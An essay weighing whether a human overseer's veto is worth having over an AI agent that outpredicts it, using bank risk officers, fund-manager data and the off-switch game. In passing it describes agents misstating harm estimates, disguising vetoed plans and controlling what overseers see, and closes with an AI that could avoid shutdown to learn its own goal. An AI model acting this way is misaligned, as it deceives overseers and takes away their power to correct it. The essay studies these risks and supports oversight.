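# Vetoing a stronger agent's actions versus outpredicting it

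## What does it mean to be outpredicted, and what is a veto?

Neither an investor nor a bank's risk officer can usually say whether a large company's share price will be higher or lower in a month. The risk officer's job is to keep the bank's losses within what it can survive. Suppose a trader at the bank wants to borrow heavily to buy $2 billion of the shares, and the bank has $150 million of capital to absorb losses. A 10 per cent fall would cost $200 million, and the bank would fail. The risk officer can work that out without predicting the price, and can forbid the trade if the bank gives the post that authority. Not every bank does. Banking Dive reported that the industry once saw the chief risk officer as holding a veto, but now tends to prefer one who leads by influence.

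An overseer who can block an AI's actions has a job more like the risk officer's than the investor's. The overseer has to stop actions that would be disastrous or serve the wrong goal, whereas an investor has to do better than everyone else who trades. Some writers on AI instead compare people overseeing a machine that predicts and plans better than they do to professional investors, who mostly fail to beat the stock market. Under that comparison, human oversight begins to seem pointless, because nobody could outguess the machine if nobody can outguess the market.

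### Why prices are hard to predict

Economists explain the investor's difficulty with the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that the price of a heavily traded share already reflects the information available to traders. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he likes Super Mario. The sellers also know about Super Mario. If nobody in finance did, the first hedge fund to find out would buy shares and push the price up until the knowledge no longer offered a profit. This has almost always happened before the uncle buys.

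In its statistical form, the hypothesis is that successive changes in a share's price are independent, so a chart of past prices does not help forecast the next move. Eugene Fama (1995) describes this form for a general reader in *Random Walks in Stock Market Prices*.

None of this means the prices are correct. Knowledge at Wharton reported an exchange in which the economist Richard Thaler argued against Burton Malkiel, a well-known defender of efficient markets, that prices nobody can predict "may be very wrong". Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and wish economists had called the idea the "inexploitable prices hypothesis". A company's shares may trade at twice what they are worth. Under the hypothesis, you still can't tell from what you know whether the price is too high or too low, so you can't profit from the error.

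It also allows someone to know a good deal about risk. Suppose a share priced at $100 has a 90 per cent chance of rising to $101 tomorrow and a 10 per cent chance of dropping to $91. The expected change is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $9 = 0, so nobody can expect to make money from knowing these odds. But someone who knows them can tell that a small gain is likely and that a large loss will happen occasionally. The risk officer needs to know only these risks, not how to make money from the share.

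Kellogg Insight's *The Groucho Marx Theory of Efficient Markets* points out that the efficient market hypothesis holds only while enough investors disbelieve it, spend money on research and trade against prices they think are wrong. If too few do so, prices may drift away from value. An AI system may have no such crowd correcting its choices for profit. If its judgements are as hard to beat as share prices, the reason must be its own ability, which the market's record cannot establish.

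### Efficiency relative to an observer

In *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered mathematics and AI alignment, Yudkowsky extended the economists' idea beyond markets. The stronger party, here called the agent, may be a person, a firm or an AI system, and it proposes or takes actions. The agent doesn't have to be perfect to be efficient relative to an observer within some domain, but it must make no real error that the observer can systematically predict. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is efficient relative to most chess players but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program that beats him.

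The first of the definition's two parts, *epistemic* efficiency, concerns estimates. A superintelligent machine could not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but it would be odd to expect its estimate to be 10 per cent too low because it might overlook how light hydrogen atoms are. If we can foresee an error by reasoning, the machine can do the same reasoning and would already have corrected it. In symbols, if X is the true number and A the agent's estimate, the observer's expectation of X − A is zero, given everything the observer knows, including A itself. To outpredict the agent is to break this condition by knowing which way its estimates err, or to make estimates that are more accurate on average.

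An agent is *instrumentally* efficient relative to an observer if the expected value of the agent's utility, U_A, is at least as high under its own strategy as under any strategy *s* the observer can think of. U_A is a number measuring how well an outcome satisfies the agent's preferences.

Chess programs show what crossing this threshold looks like. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares an engine from 1985 with one from 2015. A decent amateur could notice that the older engine moved its queen more often than winning required, and could exploit the habit, but can find no such habit in the newer one. When the newer engine makes a strange move, the amateur should conclude that the move is stronger than it looks or that their own preferred move had a flaw. Yudkowsky made an exception for the best human players. When he wrote the article, he thought it reasonable to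 take seriously a grandmaster who had hours to study the position and believed the engine had missed something.

The words "under its own preferences" matter most for what follows. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why in another part of their supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. Two minds that start from the same information and become very good at prediction will tend to agree, because there is one world to check predictions against, but two minds that become very good at getting what they want may work against each other, as able generals do on opposite sides of a war. The inequality that defines instrumental efficiency contains U_A but not U_O, the observer's utility. An agent can therefore satisfy it while doing things that are terrible for the observer, and the observer may be able to see this, just as people who lose to Carlsen often know well before the end that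 his moves are bad for them.

Arbital explicitly rules out share prices as an example of instrumental efficiency, because they are estimates and not choices among plans. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded market and get back a nuclear power plant designed at least as well as any a human could propose. Companies do choose among plans, but they are far from efficient. *Corporations vs. superintelligences* notes that the share prices of large corporations are efficient although the corporations are not, and that the price often falls sharply after a company does something stupid. Sometimes the price jumps when a company finally dismisses its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had recognised as a mistake for years. The mistake persisted because those investors could not make money by correcting it. They could see a bad action but lacked the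 power to stop it, which is close to the reverse of the uncle with his Nintendo shares.

### How strong an assumption is this?

Yudkowsky and Soares use the market example to persuade readers to stop imagining a superintelligence with blind spots that a clever human could exploit, as happens in films. If a large part of the audience can see a better plan for the villain, a dangerously capable AI would see it too. They add that a player who is only moderately better than you still makes blunders that you correctly see as blunders, and the gap has to be much larger before a bad-looking move should make you doubt your own analysis. Their claim about markets is that almost nobody beats the market on most shares most of the time, and they note exceptions. Some of their friends made money by foreseeing what COVID lockdowns would do to share prices, and Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years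 on Bank of America.

In a comment on the Arbital entry, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that epistemic efficiency matters much in arguments about safety. He took the term to mean being smarter than humans in every way, and had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depend on it. Most concern systems that are smarter in some ways, and he saw no qualitative change in the safety problem when a system becomes smarter in every way. As a first step, he was willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate. A reply to his comment conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered", but defended it as a plausible result of enough cognitive power, citing market prices and game-playing programs as precedents.

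Christiano allowed one exception, writing that being smarter in every way is a fundamental threshold for how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. He meant this as a minor concession in a discussion of corporations, but an overseer's veto is an attempt by humans to do something useful, so his general doubt does not settle the question for vetoes.

Another comment on the entry tries to derive efficiency from two assumptions. The first is that a superintelligence never knowingly keeps a bias, and the second is that it is better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own estimates. It could then predict and remove any error that humans could predict. The argument is valid, but the second assumption already assumes nearly all of the conclusion. A system can be far better than people at physics and still be worse than they are at noticing a particular kind of mistake it makes.

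### What an overseer does

The overseer is the weaker party and can veto the agent's actions. A veto is the power to block a proposed action so that a fallback happens instead, such as doing nothing or keeping the present arrangement. It does not let the overseer choose a better action. In the bank example, the trader is the agent, the risk officer is the overseer, and the fallback is not buying the shares. The officer can block the purchase without knowing what the bank should buy.

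An overseer can make two kinds of judgement. A *flag* is a claim that a particular action is harmful, ideally with a reason that someone else can check, such as "A 10 per cent fall would use up more than our capital." A *clearance* is a judgement that an action has no serious harmful consequence. Clearances are harder because they have to account for every way the action might go wrong, including ways the overseer has never thought of, while a flag needs only one good reason. This difference matters for the common claim that verification (checking an answer someone else has produced) is easier than generation (producing one).

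Two numbers describe how well an overseer does. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions it vetoes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it vetoes. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the overseer vetoes 6 of the harmful ones and 99 of the other 990. The hit rate is 60 per cent and the false alarm rate is 10 per cent. Only 6 of the 105 vetoed actions are harmful, but that is about 5.7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of all actions and less than 0.5 per cent of those the overseer lets through.

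An overseer who vetoes every tenth action without looking would stop about 1 harmful action and 99 harmless ones, and a vetoed action would be no more likely to be harmful than any other. Vetoes carry information if and only if the hit rate and the false alarm rate differ. An overseer who forbids everything has a hit rate and a false alarm rate that are both 100 per cent, and so is no more informative than one who forbids nothing.

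### The argument against the veto

With these terms the pessimistic argument can take a definite shape:

1. Skilled people with strong incentives cannot beat an efficient system, as the stock market shows.
2. A superhuman AI would be efficient relative to us.
3. So our objections to its actions carry no information about whether those actions are harmful.
4. So a veto over its actions is useless.

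This argument is a reconstruction. Its first two premises draw on Yudkowsky and Soares, but they conclude that people should not build a superintelligence, because people would find no winning move against one that wanted them gone. They do not discuss an overseer's hit rate. Some comparisons of AI with markets also concern something other than forecasting. Bloomberg's *What Markets Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens by describing the market as an opaque system that makes major decisions for us and may not share our values or submit to control. In that comparison, the problem is the system's goals, and people who cannot forecast prices may still have sensible complaints about those goals.

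The disputed step is from 2 to 3, from "cannot beat" to "cannot usefully object". The step is sound for the objection "this plan will not achieve what you want", because an overseer who says this to an instrumentally efficient agent should expect to be wrong. It does not follow for the objection "this plan will achieve what you want, and it will ruin us", because the definition of efficiency does not cover whether a plan harms us.

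Epistemic efficiency offers a better defence of the step. Suppose the agent honestly reports a 1 per cent probability that an action will harm people, and its estimates of harm are efficient relative to the overseer. If the overseer has a worry, the agent has already taken into account that worry or whatever would lead the overseer to it, so the overseer's probability should stay at 1 per cent. The market analogy works well here because a share price is a published estimate that an investor can defer to.

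But the defence works only if the overseer can learn the agent's honest estimate of the harm. An agent that wants something the overseer would forbid has a reason to misstate its estimate, and an agent that merely acts may not state one. An overseer who can't find out the estimate gets little help from knowing it is excellent, and has to judge the proposed action on whatever other evidence is available. The definition of efficiency doesn't imply that this evidence is worthless.

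Suppose a beginner playing chess against Stockfish can veto any of its moves, and Stockfish must pass its turn whenever a move is vetoed. The beginner cannot outplay Stockfish or predict its next move. But recognising checkmate takes only knowledge of the rules, so a careful beginner could veto every mating move and never be checkmated. The beginner still could not confirm that a quiet early move is harmless, because the damage may not show until a dozen moves later.

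## What do fund managers' results test, and what do they leave untested?

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500 index of large American companies, regularly counts how many active funds, whose managers pick investments instead of copying an index, do worse than the market. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of active funds investing in large American companies fell behind the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79 per cent in 2025. According to *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026), the 25 years of these scorecards include only three in which most such funds beat the index.

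Active managers' results look worse over longer periods. Over the 20 years to 2025, 95 per cent of all American share funds trailed the broader S&P 1500, according to figures from the same scorecards that Swedroe cites in *Active Management's Persistent Failure*. Active managers can have a good half-year in some markets. Only 38 per cent of emerging-market share funds fell behind in early 2026, but 88 per cent did over the ten years to 2025.

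S&P has a commercial interest in these results, since index funds pay to use its indexes. The fund research firm Morningstar does a similar count but compares active funds with actual index funds, which have costs of their own. Morningstar (2026) found that just over 40 per cent of active funds of all kinds survived and beat the average comparable index fund in the year to June 2026. Among funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies, only 5 per cent did so over ten years.

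Fees explain part of the shortfall, but not most of it. *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty) reports that over the ten years to the end of 2025, 86 per cent of mutual funds that invest in large companies trailed the S&P 500 after fees, and 78 per cent trailed it before fees. For accounts that managers run for institutions such as pension funds, the figures were 87 and 82 per cent.

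Whether top funds stay on top depends on the period measured. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, found that 4.5 per cent of the large-company funds ranked in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected by chance. None of the 164 funds in the top quarter stayed in the top quarter, but this means little because chance alone would have kept fewer than one there. Of the funds in the top half in 2023, however, 49 per cent stayed there through 2025, about double the 25 per cent expected by chance.

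The same scorecard contains a pattern that luck doesn't explain well, although S&P takes the five-year figures as a sign of luck. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter over the three years to 2022, 49 per cent reached the top quarter over the next three. Only 6 per cent of the funds that had been in the top quarter stayed there. My best guess is that a fund tends to keep buying one kind of share, and different kinds do well at different times as fashions change.

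### What the scorecards count

A fund counts as underperforming if it returns even slightly less than its index, or if it closes or merges with another fund. A fund with $50 million counts as much as one with $50 billion. In 2025, for example, 82.5 per cent of "large-cap core" funds, which hold a broad mix of large companies, fell behind the S&P 500. Their simple average return was 14.3 per cent, against 17.9 per cent for the index. But Ganti also gives the average weighted by the money in each fund, which was 19.7 per cent, above the index. The gap between the two averages was the widest since 2008, so 2025 was an unusual year.

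The headline percentages also leave out how much risk a fund took. According to Arbital, people who make steady money by selling options with some simple strategy will probably lose everything one day. An option seller takes a small payment now and promises to pay out if prices move a long way. Until that happens, a fund run this way may count as a winner on every scorecard, and a risk officer who shut it down would seem to have given up profits for nothing. An overseer with a veto cares mostly about rare large losses, and a fund's average return can look good for years before one occurs.

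### Why skill may not show up in returns

William Sharpe, an economist, argued that active investors as a group can't beat the market however good they are. Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, divides everyone who holds shares in a market into two groups. Passive investors hold every share in proportion to its size, and active investors are all the rest. If passive investors hold a fraction *w* of the market's value, then before costs

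R_market = *w* × R_passive + (1 − *w*) × R_active.

Passive investors earn the market return by definition, so before costs the average actively managed dollar must earn it too. Suppose a market is worth $100 billion and rises by 10 per cent, and passive investors hold $40 billion of it. They gain $4 billion, which leaves $6 billion for the active investors, or 10 per cent of their $60 billion. If half of the active money earns 12 per cent, the other half must earn 8. Active investors pay more for research and trading, so after costs their average dollar must earn less than the average passive dollar.

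Beating the market means beating the other investors in it, so if every active investor became twice as good at analysing companies tomorrow, the average one still wouldn't beat the market. Overseers don't compete like this, because one overseer catching a dangerous action doesn't cause another to miss one.

Sharpe's argument allows individual managers to beat the index, and professionals as a group could do so at the expense of amateurs. A later reply in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, adds that the market keeps changing as companies issue and buy back shares, so even passive investors must trade, and active managers as a group can be worth their fees. Sharpe's result also concerns the average dollar, so it can't by itself explain why 79 per cent of funds fell behind.

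A different argument shows how a skilled manager can have ordinary results. In the model of Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, investors learn from past returns which managers are good and move their money to them. But a large fund is harder to run well than a small one, because its trades push prices against it and its research has to cover more ground. Investors keep adding money until they no longer expect the fund to beat the index. Let φ be the extra return they expect from the manager before any costs, C(*q*) the cost of actively managing a fund of size *q*, and *f* the fee as a share of the fund. In the simplest version of the model, money stops flowing in when

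φ = C(*q*)/*q* + *f*.

Say the fee is 1.5 per cent and each additional $100 million in a fund lowers its return by one percentage point. A manager with φ = 6.5 per cent will attract $500 million, since 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. A weaker manager with φ = 3.5 per cent will attract $200 million. Investors in both funds should then expect the index return. The better manager collects $7.5 million a year in fees and the weaker one $3 million, so their difference in skill shows up in their fees but not in their clients' returns.

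Berk and Green fitted the model to data on how long American funds survive and how money follows performance. They concluded that about 80 per cent of managers have enough skill to beat their fees on the first dollar they manage. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number, because they chose the average and spread of skill by eye to match the data, and because Farnsworth (2025) argues in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that the model mishandles changes in a fund's size that come from its investment returns.

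If investors expect to match the index after fees, the average fund should beat the index before fees. But in the institutional scorecard, the average large-company account returned 13.5 per cent a year over ten years before fees, while the S&P 500 returned 14.8 per cent. Money flowing to good managers can't explain that shortfall. So the record is evidence that most managers can't pick large American shares well enough to cover their trading costs. It is much weaker evidence that they don't understand the companies, because the people they trade against have studied them too.

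### Good at buying, bad at selling

A more direct test of skill compares what a manager did with something else the same manager could have done that day. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to 783 portfolios averaging about $573 million. Most were run for a single client, such as a pension fund. The portfolios' daily records from 2000 to 2016 include 2.4 million purchases and 2 million sales.

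The researchers compared each purchase with putting the money into a random share already in the portfolio, and each sale with keeping that share and selling another at random. After a year, the purchases had done about 1.2 percentage points better than the random alternative, and the sales had done about 0.8 points worse.

On average, these managers beat their benchmarks by about 2.6 per cent a year, which is unusual compared with the funds on S&P's scorecards. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think the difference between their buying and selling comes from attention. In interviews, managers talked mostly about finding the next thing to buy, and one called selling "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea". The trades fit this account. Managers were about 50 per cent more likely to sell shares with the best or worst recent returns than those in the middle, but their purchases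 showed hardly any such pattern. Among these extreme performers, they tended to sell the positions they had put the least work into, and those sales accounted for much of the loss.

The best evidence for the attention explanation comes from days when companies announce their earnings, which give managers a reason to look closely at shares they already own. Sales of a company's shares on its announcement day did about 1.5 percentage points better over the following year than sales on other days. Announcement-day sales beat the random alternative by roughly as much as purchases did, though there were too few to measure this precisely. Purchases were no better on announcement days than on others. Taxes probably don't explain the bad sales, because almost all of the portfolios were exempt. The effect of the managers' own trades on prices probably doesn't either, because the results changed little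 when returns were measured from a week after each trade.

The managers did worse at selling than at buying, even though selling looks like the easier job. A manager choosing what to sell has about 78 shares to consider and already knows something about each of them, while a manager choosing what to buy has thousands. So we can't assume that an overseer will be good at rejecting actions because rejecting looks simpler than creating. If an overseer chose vetoes the way these managers chose sales, its hit rate could fall below its false alarm rate, and the vetoed actions would be safer on average than the ones that went ahead.

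Selling still differs from vetoing, because a manager who needs cash has to sell something even if every share in the portfolio looks good. An overseer who sees nothing dangerous can let everything through. The managers were also ranking shares by future returns, which a veto doesn't require.

The study also suggests that someone much less skilled than the managers could have used a veto well. A pension trustee who knew nothing about shares could have blocked every sale the manager proposed, with the fallback of raising the same cash by selling a little of everything else. On the study's estimates, this would have gained about 0.8 points over a year on the money involved, before the cost of making many small trades. But the trustee would have needed to know that managers' sales tend to go wrong, and knowing this is a way of outpredicting them. The managers were not efficient relative to anyone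 who had this data, even though they were far better than the trustee at choosing what to buy. A blanket veto would also have blocked the good sales on announcement days.

### How an AI agent differs from a share price

Yudkowsky points out in Arbital that share prices are estimates, not choices among plans. Investors' failure to outguess them doesn't show whether people would recognise a harmful plan if an agent proposed one, because the investors weren't judging plans.

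Deferring to a price is also much safer than deferring to an agent. Someone who buys an index fund accepts the market's judgement and gets roughly the average return. If prices were predictably too high, investors could sell at those prices instead of buying, so someone who accepts them has no particular reason to expect to lose. Other traders want the investor's money, but the price itself has no goal. An agent may have a goal, and an overseer who always defers to the agent gets whatever it was trying to bring about. The overseer also can't take the other side of the agent's actions the way an investor can take the other side of a trade.

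Share prices have no control over what investors read, and companies announce their earnings on dates that investors know in advance. The managers above sold better on those dates. An agent that writes its own proposals, however, might control both what the overseer learns and when. That would make the overseer's job harder than the investor's, and fund returns can't be used to measure how much harder.

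Good insights also stop being profitable once people trade on them, as in the Nintendo example, which is part of why later investors find so little to exploit. But a veto stops one action without necessarily changing how the agent thinks, so an overseer who has learned to recognise a certain kind of bad plan may catch the next one too, at least until the agent adapts. However, the overseer may be the only one checking, whereas thousands of other traders can look for a mistake that one investor misses.

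## When is a veto worth having against a better predictor?

An overseer can improve the results even when it is wrong more often than the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a simple game to show how.

### The off-switch game

A robot (the agent) can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human (the overseer) to allow it or switch the robot off. If the robot is switched off, nothing happens, and this fallback is worth 0. The action's value to the human is U, which the human knows. The robot is trying to do what the human wants but is unsure what that is, because people can't write down all their preferences. We assume for now that the agent makes the same proposals whether or not anyone can veto them.

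Without a veto, the best policy is to allow the action if its average value is positive and forbid it otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). An overseer who never errs lets every good action through and turns every bad one into 0, which raises the average to E[max(U, 0)]. The veto is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose U is +10 with a 90 per cent chance and −50 with a 10 per cent chance. Acting without a check is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A perfect veto prevents the 50-point loss, which raises the average to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The veto therefore adds 5, more than the unchecked action is worth.

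Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a perfect veto never has negative value. Its value is positive whenever the action could turn out good or bad, even if the robot is almost certain that the action is good.

A human's veto can be worth having even if the human isn't good at predicting the world. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as the assistant can tell, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice says yes 60 per cent of the time, and those stays are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Alice only has to know whether she wants this hotel, even if the assistant knows far more about hotels than she does.

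### How often can the overseer be wrong?

Suppose the overseer in the first example misjudges a share *e* of both good and bad actions. The good actions it allows contribute 9(1 − *e*) and the bad actions it fails to veto subtract 5*e*, so the average is 9 − 14*e*. This is higher than the average of 4 without a veto as long as *e* is below 5/14, or about 36 per cent.

An overseer who is wrong 30 per cent of the time gets 4.8, while someone who approves everything is wrong only 10 per cent of the time and gets 4. The overseer does better despite making three times as many mistakes, because most of them lose 10, whereas each mistake from approving everything loses 50.

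The 36 per cent limit depends on the stakes. Let A be the expected benefit from the good outcomes and B the expected loss from the bad ones, which here are 9 and 5. If acting unchecked is better than doing nothing, the veto is worth having while *e* < B/(A + B). Neth considers a version of the hotel example in which the stay is worth between −10 and 90. Then A is 40.5 and B is 0.5, so asking Alice is no longer worthwhile once she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. The limit is low because a bad stay is unlikely and its average value is only −5.

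Neth uses this case to argue that uncertainty about human preferences doesn't guarantee that an AI will let people switch it off. If the AI is confident enough that an action is good, even a tiny chance of human error is a reason not to ask. That confidence may also be misplaced. An AI that estimates B at 0.5 when it is really 5 will reject a veto well worth having. The game was supposed to spare designers from having to give a machine exactly the right goals, but Neth points out that they would now have to give it the right prior beliefs about those goals, which may be just as hard.

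Mistakes also do less damage if they happen mostly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who approves an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 10, this human approves 73 per cent of the +10 actions and under 1 per cent of the −50 actions. The human is wrong about 24 per cent of the time and gets an average payoff of about 6.5. An overseer with the same error rate for both kinds of action gets 5.6.

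Real overseers may not follow this pattern. A very harmful plan with a dozen steps may be harder to recognise than a slightly harmful plan with one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the toddler would press it for reasons that have little to do with how well the car was driving.

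They also derive a formula for a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting for the human is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human approves, and π′ is how steeply this probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overturns what the robot would have done alone. If the switch were pressed at random, approval wouldn't depend on U, so π′ would be 0 and each reversal would lose |μ| of value on average. The human's general forecasting ability isn't in the formula, and it matters only if it makes their approval follow the action's value more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on five statistics.

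### A veto is not advice

A veto can do harm even when it carries useful information, because the agent has to obey it. Neth contrasts this with a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good. Under the theorem, someone who maximises expected utility and is certain to update their beliefs correctly never expects to do worse by getting free information before deciding.

If the overseer in the first example is wrong 40 per cent of the time, an objection raises the probability of harm from 10 to about 14 per cent. The action is still worth about 1.4 on average, so an agent that shares the overseer's goals would consider the objection, go ahead anyway and get the usual average of 4. If the agent has to obey, the average falls to 3.4. Letting the agent decide and making it obey start to give different results at an error rate of 36 per cent, above which an objection is too weak to change a well-meaning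 agent's mind.

Advice is at least as good as a veto if the agent shares the overseer's goals and reasons well. A binding veto makes sense when the overseer doubts either condition. Neth gives some reasons to doubt that an agent will reason well. For example, exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case lead an agent to avoid information. With a superhuman predictor, though, the more serious doubt is about its goals.

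### Rare disasters

An overseer of a capable agent may have to look for a few terrible actions among thousands of good ones. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *L* the loss when a harmful action goes ahead, and *G* the benefit of a harmless one. With hit rate *h* and false alarm rate *f*, the veto's average gain per proposal is

*phL* − (1 − *p*)*fG*.

The overseer prevents losses of *phL* and throws away benefits of (1 − *p*)*fG*.

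Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, the loss from a harmful action (*L*) is 1,000 and the gain from a harmless one (*G*) is 1. Even with no veto, the average proposal is worth about 0.90, so the agent is worth using. An overseer who catches half of the harmful actions and blocks 2 per cent of the harmless ones adds 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 per proposal. If the same overseer blocks 10 per cent of the harmless ones, the veto loses 0.05 per proposal, because it prevents 0.05 in harm but gives up 0.10 in gains.

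The veto pays on average when

*h*/*f* > (1 − *p*)*G*/(*pL*),

which is about 10 in this example. The overseer has to be roughly ten times as likely to veto a harmful action as a harmless one. It isn't enough for the two rates to differ.

Whether a veto is worth having depends on the points it gains and loses, not on the overseer's average accuracy. Over 10,000 proposals, one of them harmful, the overseer with a 2 per cent false alarm rate is right about 98 per cent of the time, while someone who approves everything is right 99.99 per cent of the time. But the overseer gives up about 200 points by blocking harmless actions and avoids an expected loss of 500 by halving the chance that the harmful action gets through.

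Sensible vetoes will therefore usually block harmless actions. An overseer who wants the best average outcome should block any action whose probability of harm is above *G*/(*L* + *G*), or about 0.1 per cent. Even an overseer who is 99.8 per cent sure that a proposal is harmless should veto it. An investor would gain nothing from being wrong that often about which shares to avoid, but a bank's risk officer with the same error rate might be doing a good job.

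As harmful proposals become rarer, the overseer has to be more selective. If one proposal in a million is harmful and *L* is still 1,000, the ratio has to be about 1,000. An overseer who catches half of the harmful actions can then block at most 1 in 2,000 harmless ones. But if the harm is worse and *L* is 500,000, a ratio of 2 is enough. So a mediocre overseer is worth keeping for a very reliable agent only if the agent's rare harmful actions do enough damage.

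An overseer can improve the average outcome and still leave the agent unsafe. The table gives the chance of getting through 10,000 proposals without a disaster, assuming each proposal is an independent risk.

| Overseer | Average gain per proposal | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 0 | 37% |
| *h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.02 | +0.03 | 61% |
| *h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.10 | −0.05 | 61% |
| *h* = 0.99, *f* = 0.10 | −0.001 | 99% |
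| Vetoes everything | −0.90 | 100% |

The overseer with the best average result still leaves a 39 per cent chance of disaster, while one who catches 99 per cent of harmful actions does very slightly worse on average but almost eliminates that risk.

Which overseer is better depends on whether 1,000 is the full loss. A bank that fails loses its capital and every profit it would have made later. If counting those later profits raises *L* to 5,000, the stricter overseer gains about 0.40 per proposal and the more lenient one 0.23. When a disaster would wipe out all later gains, the hit rate matters much more than it does in a calculation for a single action.

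### When the agent shares the overseer's goals

In the off-switch game, the human's objections are informative even though the robot may predict nearly everything better, because the human knows what the human wants and the robot doesn't. The robot therefore isn't efficient relative to the human on the question that decides whether the action is good, so the argument from markets that objections to a better predictor are uninformative doesn't apply.

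The overseer loses that advantage if the agent shares the overseer's goals and knows at least as much about whether each action serves them. In the first example, an agent that could tell the +10 actions from the −50 actions would propose only the +10 ones. A perfect overseer would then never veto anything, and one who is wrong a share *e* of the time would lose an average of 10*e* per proposal by vetoing good actions. The argument from markets is right in this case, and the veto has zero or negative value.

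Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their game, the human and the AI have the same payoff, but each sees only part of the situation. If the human's observations add nothing about the situation to what the AI has already seen, there is a best joint plan in which the AI never waits for approval. If the AI's observations add nothing to what the human has seen, there is a best joint plan in which the AI always waits. The decision should go to whichever side has all the relevant information that the other has, even if that side doesn't know everything.

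The result applies only to agents whose model of what people want is complete. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders from a fallible human and infers from them what the human really wants. If its model of the human is correct, a robot that acts on its best estimate does at least as well on average as one that simply obeys, and it does better when the human makes mistakes. But if the model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should, and obeying can work better. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards too many features.

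Arbital's definition of efficiency excludes this failure. An efficient agent can always learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any human's, so its model can represent everything the overseer cares about. Anyone giving up a veto on these grounds first needs a reason to believe that the actual agent can learn such a model. An excellent record of predicting share prices or protein structures doesn't provide one, because it doesn't show that the agent understands what people want or is trying to bring it about.

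### When the agent has other goals

The risk officer can accept every forecast the trader makes and still be right to forbid the $2 billion purchase, which would ruin the bank if the price fell by 10 per cent. Suppose they agree that a rise and a fall of that size are equally likely. The trade then gives the bank an even chance of failing. The trader receives 1 per cent of any profit as a bonus and pays nothing towards a loss, so the trade also gives the trader an even chance of a $2 million bonus, worth $1 million on average.

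An efficient agent's proposal shows what serves the agent, but whether it also serves the overseer depends on how their goals are related. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the overseer can veto the action without examining it, simply because the agent prefers it to the fallback. At the other extreme, Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* notes that some differences in goals cause no conflict, for example when the best achievable outcome is the same for both. Between these extremes, the overseer has to examine what the action does.

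If the agent shares the overseer's goals, the veto becomes less valuable as the agent becomes more capable. If their goals differ, a more capable agent gets closer to achieving its own, which may harm the overseer more, so the veto becomes more valuable as long as the overseer can still recognise the harm.

Even a perfect veto gives the overseer only part of what they want. Suppose the agent can choose between a plan worth 9 to itself and −50 to the overseer, and another worth 8 to itself and 10 to the overseer. The agent proposes the first plan, and the overseer vetoes it and gets 0, although the second plan would have given them 10. An agent that adapts to vetoes might propose the second plan next, or it might try to disguise the first.

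Overseers will rarely know for certain which kind of agent they have, and an overseer who is 90 per cent sure that a veto is pointless can still have good reason to keep it. The example with +10 and −50 can also describe this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent shares the overseer's goals and is proposing something worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance that it has other goals and is proposing something worth −50. As before, the veto is worth having if the overseer is wrong less than 36 per cent of the time.

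The agent may see no reason to accept a veto. In the off-switch game, it accepts one because it learns something about U from the human's choice. Arbital describes an AI that is unsure which of three goals is right. It starts to pursue one, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and infers that it has picked the wrong goal. Shutting down may then look like the best option, because the programmers know which goal is right and the AI doesn't. But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, study people until it has nothing more to learn about its goal, and then act with no further reason to defer.

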